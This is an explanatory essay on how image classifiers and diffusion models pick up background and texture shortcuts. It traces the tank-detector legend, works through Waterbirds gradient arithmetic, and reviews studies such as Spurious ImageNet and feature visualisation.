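# Background and Texture Cues in Image Classifiers and Image Generators

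## The tank detector that learned the weather

An image classifier is a model that takes an image and returns a label, such as "cow" or "tank", or a score for each label on a fixed list. A generative model produces new images like the ones in its training data, often from a written prompt. Engineers build both by training neural networks on photographs. Objects in photographs seldom appear alone; cows stand on grass and aeroplanes have sky behind them. A network can therefore learn to associate the label "cow" with grass as well as, or instead of, the animal. It can also learn the texture of an object's surface but little about its outline. Researchers have found these effects in classifiers and related ones in image generators. When engineers synthesised pictures of dumbbells from one classifier, the dumbbells had arms attached.

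The best-known example, in print since the early 1990s, is a story about a military tank detector. The story is probably untrue, but it is still a good example because every part of the fault is easy to see.

### The story and the terms it needs

Fraser (1998) sets the story in the 1980s. Researchers working for the Pentagon took 100 photographs of tanks hiding behind trees and 100 of trees with no tanks. They put half of each group in a vault and showed the rest to a neural network one at a time, changing its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) whenever it gave a wrong answer, until it got every photo right. To check that it hadn't just memorised them, the researchers tested it on the 100 photos from the vault, and it got all of those right too. The Pentagon was pleased but a little suspicious, so it commissioned a new set of photos, on which the network's answers were random. After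 a long time, someone noticed that all the tank pictures in the original 200 were taken on a cloudy day and all the others on a sunny one, so the network had sorted them by the colour of the sky.

A classifier learns by lowering its training loss, which measures how far its answers on the training images are from the correct labels. In practice, the training procedure calculates how to change the weights, rather than changing them at random after each mistake as Fraser describes. The loss depends only on the answers, so a correct "tank" counts the same whether the classifier relied on a gun barrel or a grey sky.

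A cue is any property of an image that a model can use as evidence for a label. The gun barrel is a cue, and so is the sky, which is part of the background, meaning everything in the image outside the labeled object. In Fraser's 200 photographs, the link between cloud and tank is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but not everywhere people use the model. A classifier that relies on such a link has learned a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. They argue that many of deep learning's seemingly separate failures are symptoms of this one problem.

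The training distribution is the population of images, with their relative frequencies, from which the training set is sampled. The test distribution is the population from which the test images come. The network could pass the test on the photos in the vault because they came from the training distribution, and still fail on the Pentagon's fresh photos because they came from a different one.

### Why the vault test could not reveal the fault

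In the original 200 photographs, the sky is cloudy whenever there is a tank and sunny whenever there isn't. A rule that labels a photo "tank" when it contains a tank therefore gives the same results as a rule that labels it "tank" when the sky is cloudy, and both score 100 out of 100 on the pictures in the vault. Both would still score perfectly on a million pictures from the same two days. Telling the rules apart requires a photo of a tank in sunshine or of an empty forest under cloud.

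The random results on the fresh photos follow from the same arithmetic. Half of the fresh photos contain tanks. Suppose a fraction c of the fresh photos have cloudy skies, and the weather is no longer related to the presence of tanks. The weather rule is then right on the cloudy photos with tanks (a share of 0.5c) and the sunny photos without them (a share of 0.5(1 − c)), which add up to one half whatever c is. The network applies the same rule in both tests, but in the fresh photos the weather carries no information about the tanks.

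The vault test does detect memorisation. Fraser's researchers held photos back because they worried that the network had stored 100 special cases, in which case it would fail on pictures it had never seen. The test properly ruled this out, but they also took the result to show that the network had learned to recognise tanks. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) makes the general point that a shortcut solution has about the same loss as the ideal solution on the training distribution but generalises very poorly outside it. Its example is a cow classifier that has learned the usual surroundings of cows, which would pass a test on more images of the same kind and fail on pictures of cows in a home.

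Real data sets are seldom as clean as the one in the story. If five of the hundred vault photos had broken the pattern, the weather rule would still have classified 95 correctly, and most people would have taken it for a good detector with a few unlucky errors.

### Where the story came from

Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, searched for a primary source for more than half a decade without finding one, and collected many retellings that cannot all be true. In Fraser's version, the tanks were photographed under clouds. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, put the tanks in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud, and the network learns to tell woods with shadows from woods without. Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at MIT, left out the weather when he told the story on camera in 2011. In his account, recorded in Web of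 Stories' *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*, a laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently, so one set of pictures came out a little darker, and the perceptron (an early kind of neural network) was measuring the total light in the scene. He said the researchers discovered this within hours, and he described no failed demonstration.

Other versions change more of the story. In Blay Whitby's 2012 textbook, the photographer took the pictures with tanks in the morning and the empty scenes in the afternoon, so the detector could tell them apart by the angle of the shadows. In N. Katherine Hayles's version, the detector has to distinguish real tanks from plywood ones. A 2002 lecture at Rice University sets the story in the Gulf War, with friendly tanks in flattering photographs under blue skies and enemy tanks in blurry spy photographs. Robot tanks trained on these pictures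 start firing on overcast days. Chris Brew recalled hearing a version about pigeons in 1984.

Some of the differences between versions change the lesson. In some, the network fails on held-out pictures from the original batch. Branwen points out that this would be overfitting (fitting accidents of individual training examples) rather than the result of a biased data set. People who retell the story often don't notice that they have changed which fault it describes.

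Dreyfus and Dreyfus published the earliest version anyone seems to have found, and they called it a "legend". Kaufman (2015), in *Detecting Tanks*, noticed that Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story in another book that year in nearly the same words, but without the word "legend". Neither text cites a source, and later writers cite Dreyfus or each other. Kaufman also doubted the story because nobody who worked on the project has ever come forward, and because it lets listeners feel cleverer than the experts of the day. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, includes the story as *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*, but its report on the incident is Branwen's essay arguing that it never took place.

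The tank story may have some basis in a meeting that Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist active in image processing in the 1960s, described in an email. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *machine learning and unintended consequences* posted the email there. Fredkin wrote that about half a century earlier, he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where someone presented a paper on training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture of a field. At the end, he stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without from a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but did not claim that anyone ever checked this.

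Branwen uses this to reconstruct the story's history. He thinks the talk presented the work that became Kanal and Randall (1964), *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*, which describes a two-level statistical classifier for finding targets in aerial photographs. In his account, the audience liked Fredkin's question and repeated it until it was being told as fact. Kanal and Randall could not easily have answered the rumour, because the Army classified the project's final reports. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the Army did so because the method worked well. People retelling the story then had to invent the missing details, such as where the difference in brightness came from and how anyone discovered it, until Dreyfus's printed version fixed them.

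This reconstruction is good but conjectural. Fredkin names neither the speaker nor the year. He remembers a random net and pictures of a field, whereas Kanal and Randall worked with aerial photographs and, by Kanal's account, estimated their weights statistically instead of training them step by step. Their paper is also not the only record of such work. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, a technical report that the CIA released in 2005, lists "tanks-versus-background" experiments next to an adaptive learning program. If Branwen has the right project, though, the story is unfair to it. An earlier report from the same group describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the image, which would prevent a classifier from using it as a cue.

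### The fault made to order

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, recreated the story with a real model. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and fine-tuned a CLIP vision transformer on them. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with captions, and a vision transformer is a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of images.

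They then showed 30 of the training images in order of the classifier's certainty, and the tanks and the forests separated perfectly. Next they did the same with 30 random images from a second, unlabelled collection in which the link between light and tanks was weaker. This time the tanks and the forests did not separate, and the "tank" end of the row had more pictures without a tank than with one.

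The second half of their post describes a remedy, an algorithm that looks for a second rule that fits the same labels. It then picks out the unlabelled images on which the two rules disagree most, so that a person can see what each rule responds to. In their example, looking at the two most extreme images is enough to choose between the rules, and they report that the classifier for the second rule sorts the unlabelled tank pictures correctly.

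This is thin evidence. The post advertises a company's own method, gives neither accuracy figures nor the size of either collection, and leaves the workings of the algorithm to a later paper. The authors infer from how the classifier ordered the pictures that it used brightness. They do not report the obvious check of darkening a single tank photograph to see whether its score falls. They also built the data set to produce the failure. Still, the demonstration shows that even a large network pretrained on a great many images can learn to sort tank photographs by brightness when the data allow it.

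### Whether the story exaggerates

Branwen would rather people stopped telling the story, partly because it is false and partly because he thinks it gives a wrong idea of how serious the problem is.

For the technical part of the case, he lists reasons, based on the methods of 2017, why a network would now be unlikely to sort photographs by brightness without anyone noticing. Engineers routinely rescale pixel values, which removes much of the difference between a bright picture and a dim one. They also train on altered copies of each image (cropped, flipped, recoloured, brightened, darkened), so that overall brightness stops predicting the label. Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, apply small filters across the whole picture and tend to respond to edges and local patterns rather than global averages. Most projects start from a network already trained to distinguish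 a thousand kinds of object. Researchers can also use heatmaps to see which parts of an image most affect the output. Henderson and Rothe, who built a tool for making them, found that blocking out the sky in a picture of a tank hardly affected their classifier, while blocking out the treads did.

Branwen also cites *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), in which Torralba and Efros trained classifiers on one photo collection and tested them on another. A car classifier trained on ImageNet dropped from 57% to 36% on cars from the PASCAL collection. Branwen finds it reassuring that performance did not fall to nearly zero for any pair of collections. He adds that if biased data often made deployed systems useless, people would have plenty of real examples and would not need a fictional one from fifty years ago. A system's mistakes in use also give its builders the examples they need to correct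 it, so the problem tends to limit itself. He worries more about a system with the wrong objective, because better data will not fix that and a more capable system pursues the wrong objective more effectively.

He is right about brightness, I would say, if "right" here means that an ordinary workflow would probably catch it.

The argument doesn't extend to backgrounds in general. Brightening and darkening the training images breaks the link between light and tanks, but it doesn't remove the grass from pictures of cows. A filter that responds to local patterns will respond to grass as readily as to a cow's hide. A fall in accuracy from 57% to 36% means losing more than a third of the correct answers. Errors only help correct a system if someone notices them and feeds them back. Branwen's own page mentions a convolutional network that may have classified aeroplanes by the sky behind them, which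 is much closer to the tank story than anything about average brightness.

Besides the legend, the page includes a true story. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, had students photograph insects from 54 classes in alcohol. The specimens were in boxes sorted by class, so the students worked through one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a heatmap then showed that it was using the bubbles rather than the insects. Dietterich advised randomising the order of the work even when you don't know what you are controlling for.

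### From classifying images to generating them

In every version of the tank story, the network is a classifier, and what counts as a mistake is different for a classifier than for an image generator. A classifier reduces the whole picture to one answer, so it can identify a tank correctly from the clouds alone. A generator has to produce the whole picture, including the sky. If every tank photograph in its training set has a grey sky, a generator that puts grey skies over its tanks is reproducing its training data accurately, and the sky is an error only when a user asks for sunshine.

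Many text-to-image systems are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing noise in many steps. Training begins with an image $x_0$ and its caption $c$. The training program picks a noise level $t$ at random, draws an array $\epsilon$ of random numbers the same size as the image, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level, where the picture is almost intact, to nearly 0 at the highest, where almost nothing of it remains. The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the caption, and returns a guess $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$ at the noise. The loss is the squared error of that guess, averaged over images, noise levels and draws of noise:

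$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

The squared error is a sum over the whole image, and nothing in it singles out the object in the caption. If a tank fills a tenth of the frame, nine tenths of the terms in the sum concern forest and sky. (Stable Diffusion and similar systems first compress the image into a smaller grid of numbers and add the noise there, in which case the sum runs over the whole grid.)

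The guess that minimises the squared error is the average of all the noise arrays that could have produced this noisy image, weighted by how probable each one is given the caption. When the noise is light, the image mostly determines this average, but when the noise is heavy, the best guess depends mostly on what pictures with such captions tend to look like. That includes a grey sky if every training picture captioned "tank" had one.

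Generation runs the process in reverse. The program starts from pure noise, asks the network for its guess given the user's prompt, removes part of the predicted noise, in many versions adds a little fresh noise, and repeats at the next lower level, for anything from a few steps to a thousand. The early steps settle the large arrangement of light and dark, and the later ones fill in the detail. Most systems also strengthen the prompt by a method called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one guess with the prompt and one without it, and the program moves further in the direction of the difference:

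$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\bigr)$$

Here $\varnothing$ stands for an empty prompt, and a weight $w$ above 1 exaggerates whatever distinguishes images with this caption from images in general. If the model were trained on Fraser's photographs, such a weight would exaggerate both the tank and the clouds.

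## What images synthesised from a classifier show

Pushing an image towards a class, much as classifier-free guidance does, can produce pictures from an ordinary classifier that was never trained to generate them. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) used this method to search for images that a classifier would score highly for a given class. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached.

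The authors proposed the method as a check on training. For example, a fork needs a handle and a few tines but can be any size or colour, and a picture synthesised from the "fork" score might show whether a network has learned this. They guessed that the network's training photographs had never included a dumbbell without an arm holding it, but did not report checking the photographs.

### Climbing the class score

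Training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights, whereas synthesis keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, had already done this with a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They looked for the image $I$ that solves

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda\lVert I\rVert_2^2$$

Here $S_c(I)$ is the classifier's score for class $c$, and the second term is a penalty equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared pixel values.

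The search starts from an image with nothing in it. Google's authors used random noise, and Simonyan and colleagues used an image of zeros, which for their network represented the average training photograph. The program runs the image through the classifier and reads off the score for "dumbbell". It then calculates how fast the score would change with each pixel, using the same procedure (backpropagation) that calculates changes to the weights during training. Finally it moves every pixel a small step $\eta$ in the direction that raises the score minus the penalty, and repeats:

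$$I \leftarrow I + \eta\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - 2\lambda I\right)$$

This is gradient ascent. It stops at a local peak, so a different starting image can lead to a different picture.

The score is the raw number that the classifier computes for a class before converting the scores for all the classes into probabilities. A program could raise the probability of "dumbbell" by lowering the scores of the other 999 classes, without adding anything that looks like a dumbbell. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising the probability and got worse pictures than when they maximised the score.

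The penalty on squared pixel values prevents extreme values but does little else to make the picture look natural. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explains that an unconstrained search fills the image with fine-grained noise that the network responds to strongly. One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, which suppresses patterns that the network responds to only in one exact position. A third is to search only among images that a generative model would produce. This gives the most photographic results, but it may be unclear what came from the classifier and what from the generative model.

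That last problem doesn't affect the dumbbells much. The constraint Mordvintsev and colleagues describe requires the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. It contains no information about arms, so the arms must have come from the classifier.

### What the arm shows

The arm is in the picture because arm-like pixels raise the "dumbbell" score. This doesn't mean that the classifier would fail on a dumbbell lying alone on the floor.

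Suppose the dumbbell score $S$ depends only on the amount of dumbbell in the image, $d$, and the amount of arm, $h$, so that $S = ad + bh$. Maximising $S - \lambda(d^2 + h^2)$ gives $d = a/2\lambda$ and $h = b/2\lambda$, so the synthesised picture contains some arm whenever $b$ is above zero. Let $a = 10$ and $b = 1$. A photograph of a bare dumbbell with $d = 1$ scores 10, and the same photograph with an arm ($h = 1$) scores 11. If the highest score among the other classes is 8, the classifier labels both photographs correctly. If it is 10.5, the classifier labels only the photograph with the arm correctly. The synthesised picture is the same in both cases because the maximised formula doesn't include the scores of the other classes.

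One way to test whether the classifier needs the arm to recognise a dumbbell is to compare its accuracy on photographs of dumbbells on floors and racks, with nobody holding them, and on photographs of the same dumbbells in the same places with a hand on the bar. If accuracy is about the same on both, the classifier doesn't need the arm. Photographs of arms gripping other objects would test whether an arm alone is enough to produce the label. The Google post reports neither test.

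### Whether the pictures describe ordinary behaviour

This kind of synthesis is called feature visualisation, and it applies to units inside a network as well as to class scores. Olah and colleagues argue that it separates the things that cause a response from those that only occur alongside them. A photograph of a dumbbell may also show a bench and a mirror, and a viewer cannot tell which of these objects affect the class score. Gradient ascent should add a mirror only if the mirror raises the score.

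Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, object that a network may process synthesised images differently from photographs. As a proof of concept, they added a small circuit to Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier. The circuit contains a detector that distinguishes photographs from synthesised images with 99.49% accuracy. When the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the response of, for example, the "feather" unit, and when the input is synthesised, it passes on the response of a doughnut unit. Anyone who visualises the new unit sees a doughnut, although in photographs it responds only to feathers. Rewiring the whole last layer in this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This matters when auditing somebody else's model, but Google's researchers had no reason to tamper with their own.

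Geirhos and colleagues' test of an unmodified Inception-V1 is more relevant to the dumbbells. They synthesised an image for each class and compared the activity it produced in each layer with the activity produced by photographs. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthesised images scored near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where a synthetic cat had about as much in common with photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza did. The similarity rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues argue that different processing can lead to similar late activity, and that the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects, should already respond similarly to both kinds of image. This is their answer to the possible objection that whole objects such as arms matter mainly in the late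 layers.

They also prove a theorem that limits what can be predicted from the images on which a function $f$ is highest and lowest, and its values there. Guessing the midpoint of those two values for every other image is never wrong by more than half the range, $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$. For neural networks in general, no method using the same information can guarantee a smaller error, because there is always another network with the same highest and lowest points for which the prediction is off by at least that much on some image. In the dumbbell example, a dumbbell with an arm is a high point, and a dumbbell on a shelf is one of the images whose value has to be predicted. The theorem is about the worst case, and doesn't show how often predictions for trained networks are this far off.

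*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* concludes that these images convey less causal understanding than people had thought. Geirhos and colleagues still consider them useful for exploring a network, though not for confirming a hypothesis about it, and recommend looking at real images as well. It seems right to treat the arm in the dumbbell images the same way, as a good reason to test the classifier on real photographs of dumbbells.

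### From one dumbbell to a thousand classes

One picture per class gives little idea of how common such cues are. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, recorded an Inception-V1 network's internal activity at one random spot in each of a million ImageNet photographs, averaged similar recordings and synthesised an image for each average. One region of the resulting map showed only water, but the activity there supported the classes "starfish", "sea lion" and "stingray".

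Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, made the search systematic. They used a robust network, one trained on images altered to fool it, because altering an image to excite a unit in such a network tends to produce something a person can recognise. The network's last hidden layer has 2,048 units, and each class score is a weighted sum of their activities. For each of 232 classes, they took the five units that contributed most to the score on average, giving 1,160 class-unit pairs. Crowd workers looked at the five photographs that excited each unit most, along with heat maps and versions altered to excite it further, and judged whether the unit responded to the object, a separate object or the background. In one example, the heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the unit responded to the wires.

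The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 class-unit pairs to be spurious, spread over 93 classes. They judged all five units spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". The 232 classes came from the top and bottom of the accuracy rankings of several models, so these proportions don't apply to ImageNet as a whole.

Singla and Feizi then added noise to the regions that these units picked out and measured the drop in accuracy of an ordinary, non-robust ResNet-50. On "drake" (a male duck), the classifier was 95.4% accurate on clean images. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. The classifier therefore relied more on the water than on the head, a kind of result that the dumbbell pictures could not provide. Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious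 Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, used heat maps alone and found similar cases with racquets and tennis courts, and with trains and tracks.

The converse question, whether the surroundings are enough without the object, is the subject of Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They call a cue harmful if it triggers the label by itself. Instead of single units, they look for combinations of units along which the training photographs of a class differ most from one another (a principal component analysis). This splits the score for class $k$ into one contribution per component plus a constant:

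$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

The method starts from a plain grey image and changes the pixels by a small, limited amount to raise a single $\alpha_l^{(k)}$. For one component of "hummingbird", this produced an image of a bird feeder with no bird. A researcher reviewed ten components for every ImageNet class, at about 45 seconds a class, and a second person checked the findings. They found 322 harmful cues in 233 classes.

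Then they confirmed the cues on real photographs. They sorted the nine million pictures in the OpenImages collection by $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ and looked for ones that showed the cue but not the object, adding some from Flickr where OpenImages had too few. Four different classifiers labelled bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Some of the feeders had bees on them, but the label was still "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. About 15% of the hummingbird photographs in the training set show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one.

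The resulting data set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. To score a classifier, Neuhaus and colleagues compute the probability that a real test photograph of a class, such as hummingbird, gets a higher probability for that class than a photograph of the cue alone, and average this over the 100 cues. A perfect score is 1. ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, scored 0.803 when trained only on the standard thousand classes. When first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, it scored 0.910. The set includes only photographs that at least two of four classifiers got wrong, so the scores describe selected hard cases, not how often classifiers mistake feeders for hummingbirds in general.

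Removing the harmful components' positive contribution to the class score raised the robust network's result from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the lost correct answers had relied on the surroundings rather than the object, which cropping had often removed from test photographs of classes such as "puck".

The number of classes found to have such cues depends on the method. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, a search of single units across all 1,000 classes, using looser criteria, found 630 spurious features in 357 classes. *SpurLens* (2025) cites that line of work as showing that nearly two thirds of the classes had no detected cue. But the search examined only five units per class, and when Neuhaus and colleagues compared the two methods on the same network, none of the five units for "hummingbird" picked up the bird feeder. Singla and Feizi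 had also found more spurious units ranked fourth and fifth than ranked higher, which suggests that examining more units per class would reveal more cues.

### Using a generator to find the cues

A photograph that fools one classifier may not fool another. In *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that a robust ResNet-50 wrongly labelled 93% of the 75 photographs in Spurious ImageNet's hummingbird class as hummingbirds, while a vision transformer did so for only 33%. To get images that fool classifiers more consistently, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on six photographs per class that had fooled all four of their test classifiers.

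The researchers generated 75 new images for each of six classes. The vision transformer labelled 98% of the hummingbird set "hummingbird", and all four classifiers labelled every image in the gondola set "gondola". The koala images worked less well, with 52% to 79% labelled "koala". However, the same four classifiers had selected the training photographs, so the experiment doesn't show that the images would fool other classifiers.

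The follow-up experiments show that "red flower" is an incomplete description of what triggers the "hummingbird" label. Changing the colour of a red flower changed the label, but a backpack in the flower's style did not get the label. When MaungMaung and colleagues put the flower in a new setting, such as a beach or a market, the images fooled the classifiers consistently only if the new background came out blurred.

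*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses generated images to counter a classifier's shortcuts. SpurLens, which tests language models that accept images, uses GPT-4 to list things that commonly appear with an object, then compares the model's accuracy on real photographs with and without each one. It can only test cues that GPT-4 lists. *UNBOX* (2026) refines a written prompt using only the classifier's output probabilities, without access to the weights or training data. For "baseball player", the refined description was mostly about outdoor sport in general, and for "daisy" it was more about the vegetation behind the flower than the flower's shape. Testing the classifier on photographs of the same vegetation without daisies would show whether the vegetation alone is enough to trigger the label.

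## Why training rewards background cues

The feeder probably came to affect the "hummingbird" score because so many of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs show one. Nobody chose how many would, which makes the effect of that number hard to study. So for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a data set in which they controlled how strongly object and background were linked. Waterbirds is now a popular benchmark for this problem, and its numbers are small enough to work through by hand.

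### A data set with a known shortcut

Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes, bamboo forests and broadleaf forests. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as "waterbird" and all other species as "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.

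| Group | Training images | Rule "water means waterbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | right |

The four counts come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). That paper matches the counts to the groups in a different order, but Sagawa and colleagues describe the group of 56 as waterbirds on land.

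A rule that ignores the bird and looks only for water is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95%, but wrong on all 240 images in the two small groups. Average accuracy doesn't show this failure, so Sagawa and colleagues also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, which is 0% for the water rule. In the test set, they put half of each kind of bird on each background to have enough of the rare combinations to measure. They then weight each group by its share of the training set when calculating average accuracy.

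Standard training minimises the average loss over all the training images. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 fine-tuned this way on these images was 97.3% accurate on average and 60.0% accurate on its worst group. It had clearly learned more than the water rule, but it still misclassified four in ten of the birds in that group.

### How the push to learn the bird fades

With only two labels, the network can compute a single score $s$ and convert it into a probability $p$ that the bird is a waterbird. The label $y$ is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and the usual loss, called cross-entropy, compares the two:

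$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad L = -y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Differentiating the loss with respect to the score gives a very simple result:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = p - y$$

The weights affect the loss only through the score, so each image changes each weight in proportion to that image's $p - y$. At the start, $p$ is about 0.5, so $|p - y|$ is about 0.5 for every image.

Suppose the network then learns only the background, and gives a probability of 0.95 to whichever label matches it. For a waterbird on water, $p - y$ has shrunk from −0.5 to −0.05. This factor scales the gradient for every weight, including weights that might have come to respond to bills and feet. The network still can't recognise the bird, but the image now pushes it towards learning the bird only a tenth as strongly as before.

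For the 240 exceptions, the push has grown. A waterbird on land gets a $p$ of 0.05, so it pushes with a strength of 0.95. Adding up the images shows where this leads. The 4,555 matching images push towards more reliance on the background with a total strength of 4,555 × 0.05 ≈ 228, and the exceptions push against it with 240 × 0.95 = 228. These cancel, so the reliance on the background stays where it is. Both kinds of image push towards learning the bird, with a total of 456, but the total at the start was 4,795 × 0.5 ≈ 2,398. The push has fallen by four fifths, and half of what remains comes from 5% of the images. (This treats the two backgrounds alike. Because landbirds outnumber waterbirds, a network that knew only the background would settle at about 98% on land and 85% on water.)

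Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give this effect its name. In their equations for how a network learns, the features are coupled, so that progress on one changes how fast the others grow. They propose to weaken the coupling by replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores. With labels written as $+1$ and $-1$, the loss becomes

$$L = \sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i^2$$

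Under plain cross-entropy, training always pushes an image's score further towards the correct label, however confident the network already is. With the penalty, every image has a best score of the same size, and training pushes the score back if it goes past that point. The network can reach this score on both the matching images and the exceptions by using the bird, but not by using the background.

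Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OFBD*, measured gradients in networks trained on long-tailed data, in which a few classes have many images and most have few. They divided the network's internal map of each image into object and background regions and calculated the background's share of the gradient,

$$R_t = \frac{G_{\text{bg},t}}{G_{\text{fg},t}+G_{\text{bg},t}}$$

where $G_{\text{fg},t}$ and $G_{\text{bg},t}$ are the total sizes of the gradient in the two regions at epoch $t$ (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Compared with its value in the first few epochs, the share rose during training, most of all for the rare classes. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a rare class has few examples of the object to learn from and little variety in its backgrounds, such as a snow fox that always appears in snow. This fits the arithmetic above, although a large gradient in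 the background only shows where training is making changes, and doesn't show how much the final answers depend on the background.

### Why the background comes first

The arithmetic relied on the assumption that the network learns the background before the bird, but counting images doesn't explain why it would. At the start of training, the total push towards using the background is 0.5 × (4,555 − 240) ≈ 2,158. The push towards using the bird is larger, at 2,398, because the bird matches the label in every image.

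The difference could come from how strongly each cue activates the network. In the simplest model, the score is a sum of features multiplied by weights. If the background feature takes values three times as large as the bird feature, its weight gets three times the gradient, and each change in that weight moves the score three times as much. After allowing for the exceptions, the background's contribution to the score grows about eight times as fast as the bird's. Such a difference in strength is plausible because a forest fills most of the frame with one colour and texture, while two birds may differ mainly in the shape of a bill.

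Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested the preference for simple cues with images that combined a handwritten digit and a small colour photograph, both of which predicted the label. Four standard architectures reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the photograph with a random one did not change their accuracy, but replacing the digit reduced it to chance. A GoogLeNet trained on the photographs alone was 95.4% accurate, so the networks had ignored a useful cue. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) analyses small networks theoretically and finds that, if the simple features are enough to classify the training set perfectly, the network can lose whatever sensitivity to the other features it had before training. Experiments on similar stacked images gave some support for this.

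The background is not always the easier cue. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the Waterbirds task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the misleading cue. The bird misled the network about as much as the background did in the ordinary task. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on the reversed task and 73.8% on the ordinary one in the same experiments. When they removed all exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background from the training set, the figures fell to 36.1% and 38.4%, respectively.

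However, these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many bird species. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained on the ordinary Waterbirds task from random weights, worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, close to the 0% of the water rule. I think this is the better evidence of which cue is easier for an untrained network to learn.

### Memorising the exceptions

In the simple model of weights and features, the network would eventually learn about birds from the exceptions. As the bird's contribution to the score grew, the loss on the matching images would fall further, and the exceptions would then outweigh them and reduce the reliance on the background. But a ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so it can also classify a waterbird on land correctly by memorizing something peculiar to that picture, such as the arrangement of the bamboo behind the bird. The loss on that image then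 falls too, and the image no longer reduces the network's reliance on the background.

In Sagawa and colleagues' results, worst-group accuracy after one epoch was 7.1% on the training images and 6.7% on the test images. If the worst group in training was the waterbirds on land, the network got four of the 56 right. After 300 epochs, worst-group accuracy was 100% on the training images and 60.0% on the test images. Most of the improvement on the exceptions therefore carried over to new images, but the 40-point gap is what you'd expect if the network had memorised many of the training exceptions.

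Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, draw on earlier work to describe the same sequence, in which a classifier first uses the spurious cue confidently and then overfits the examples where the cue fails.

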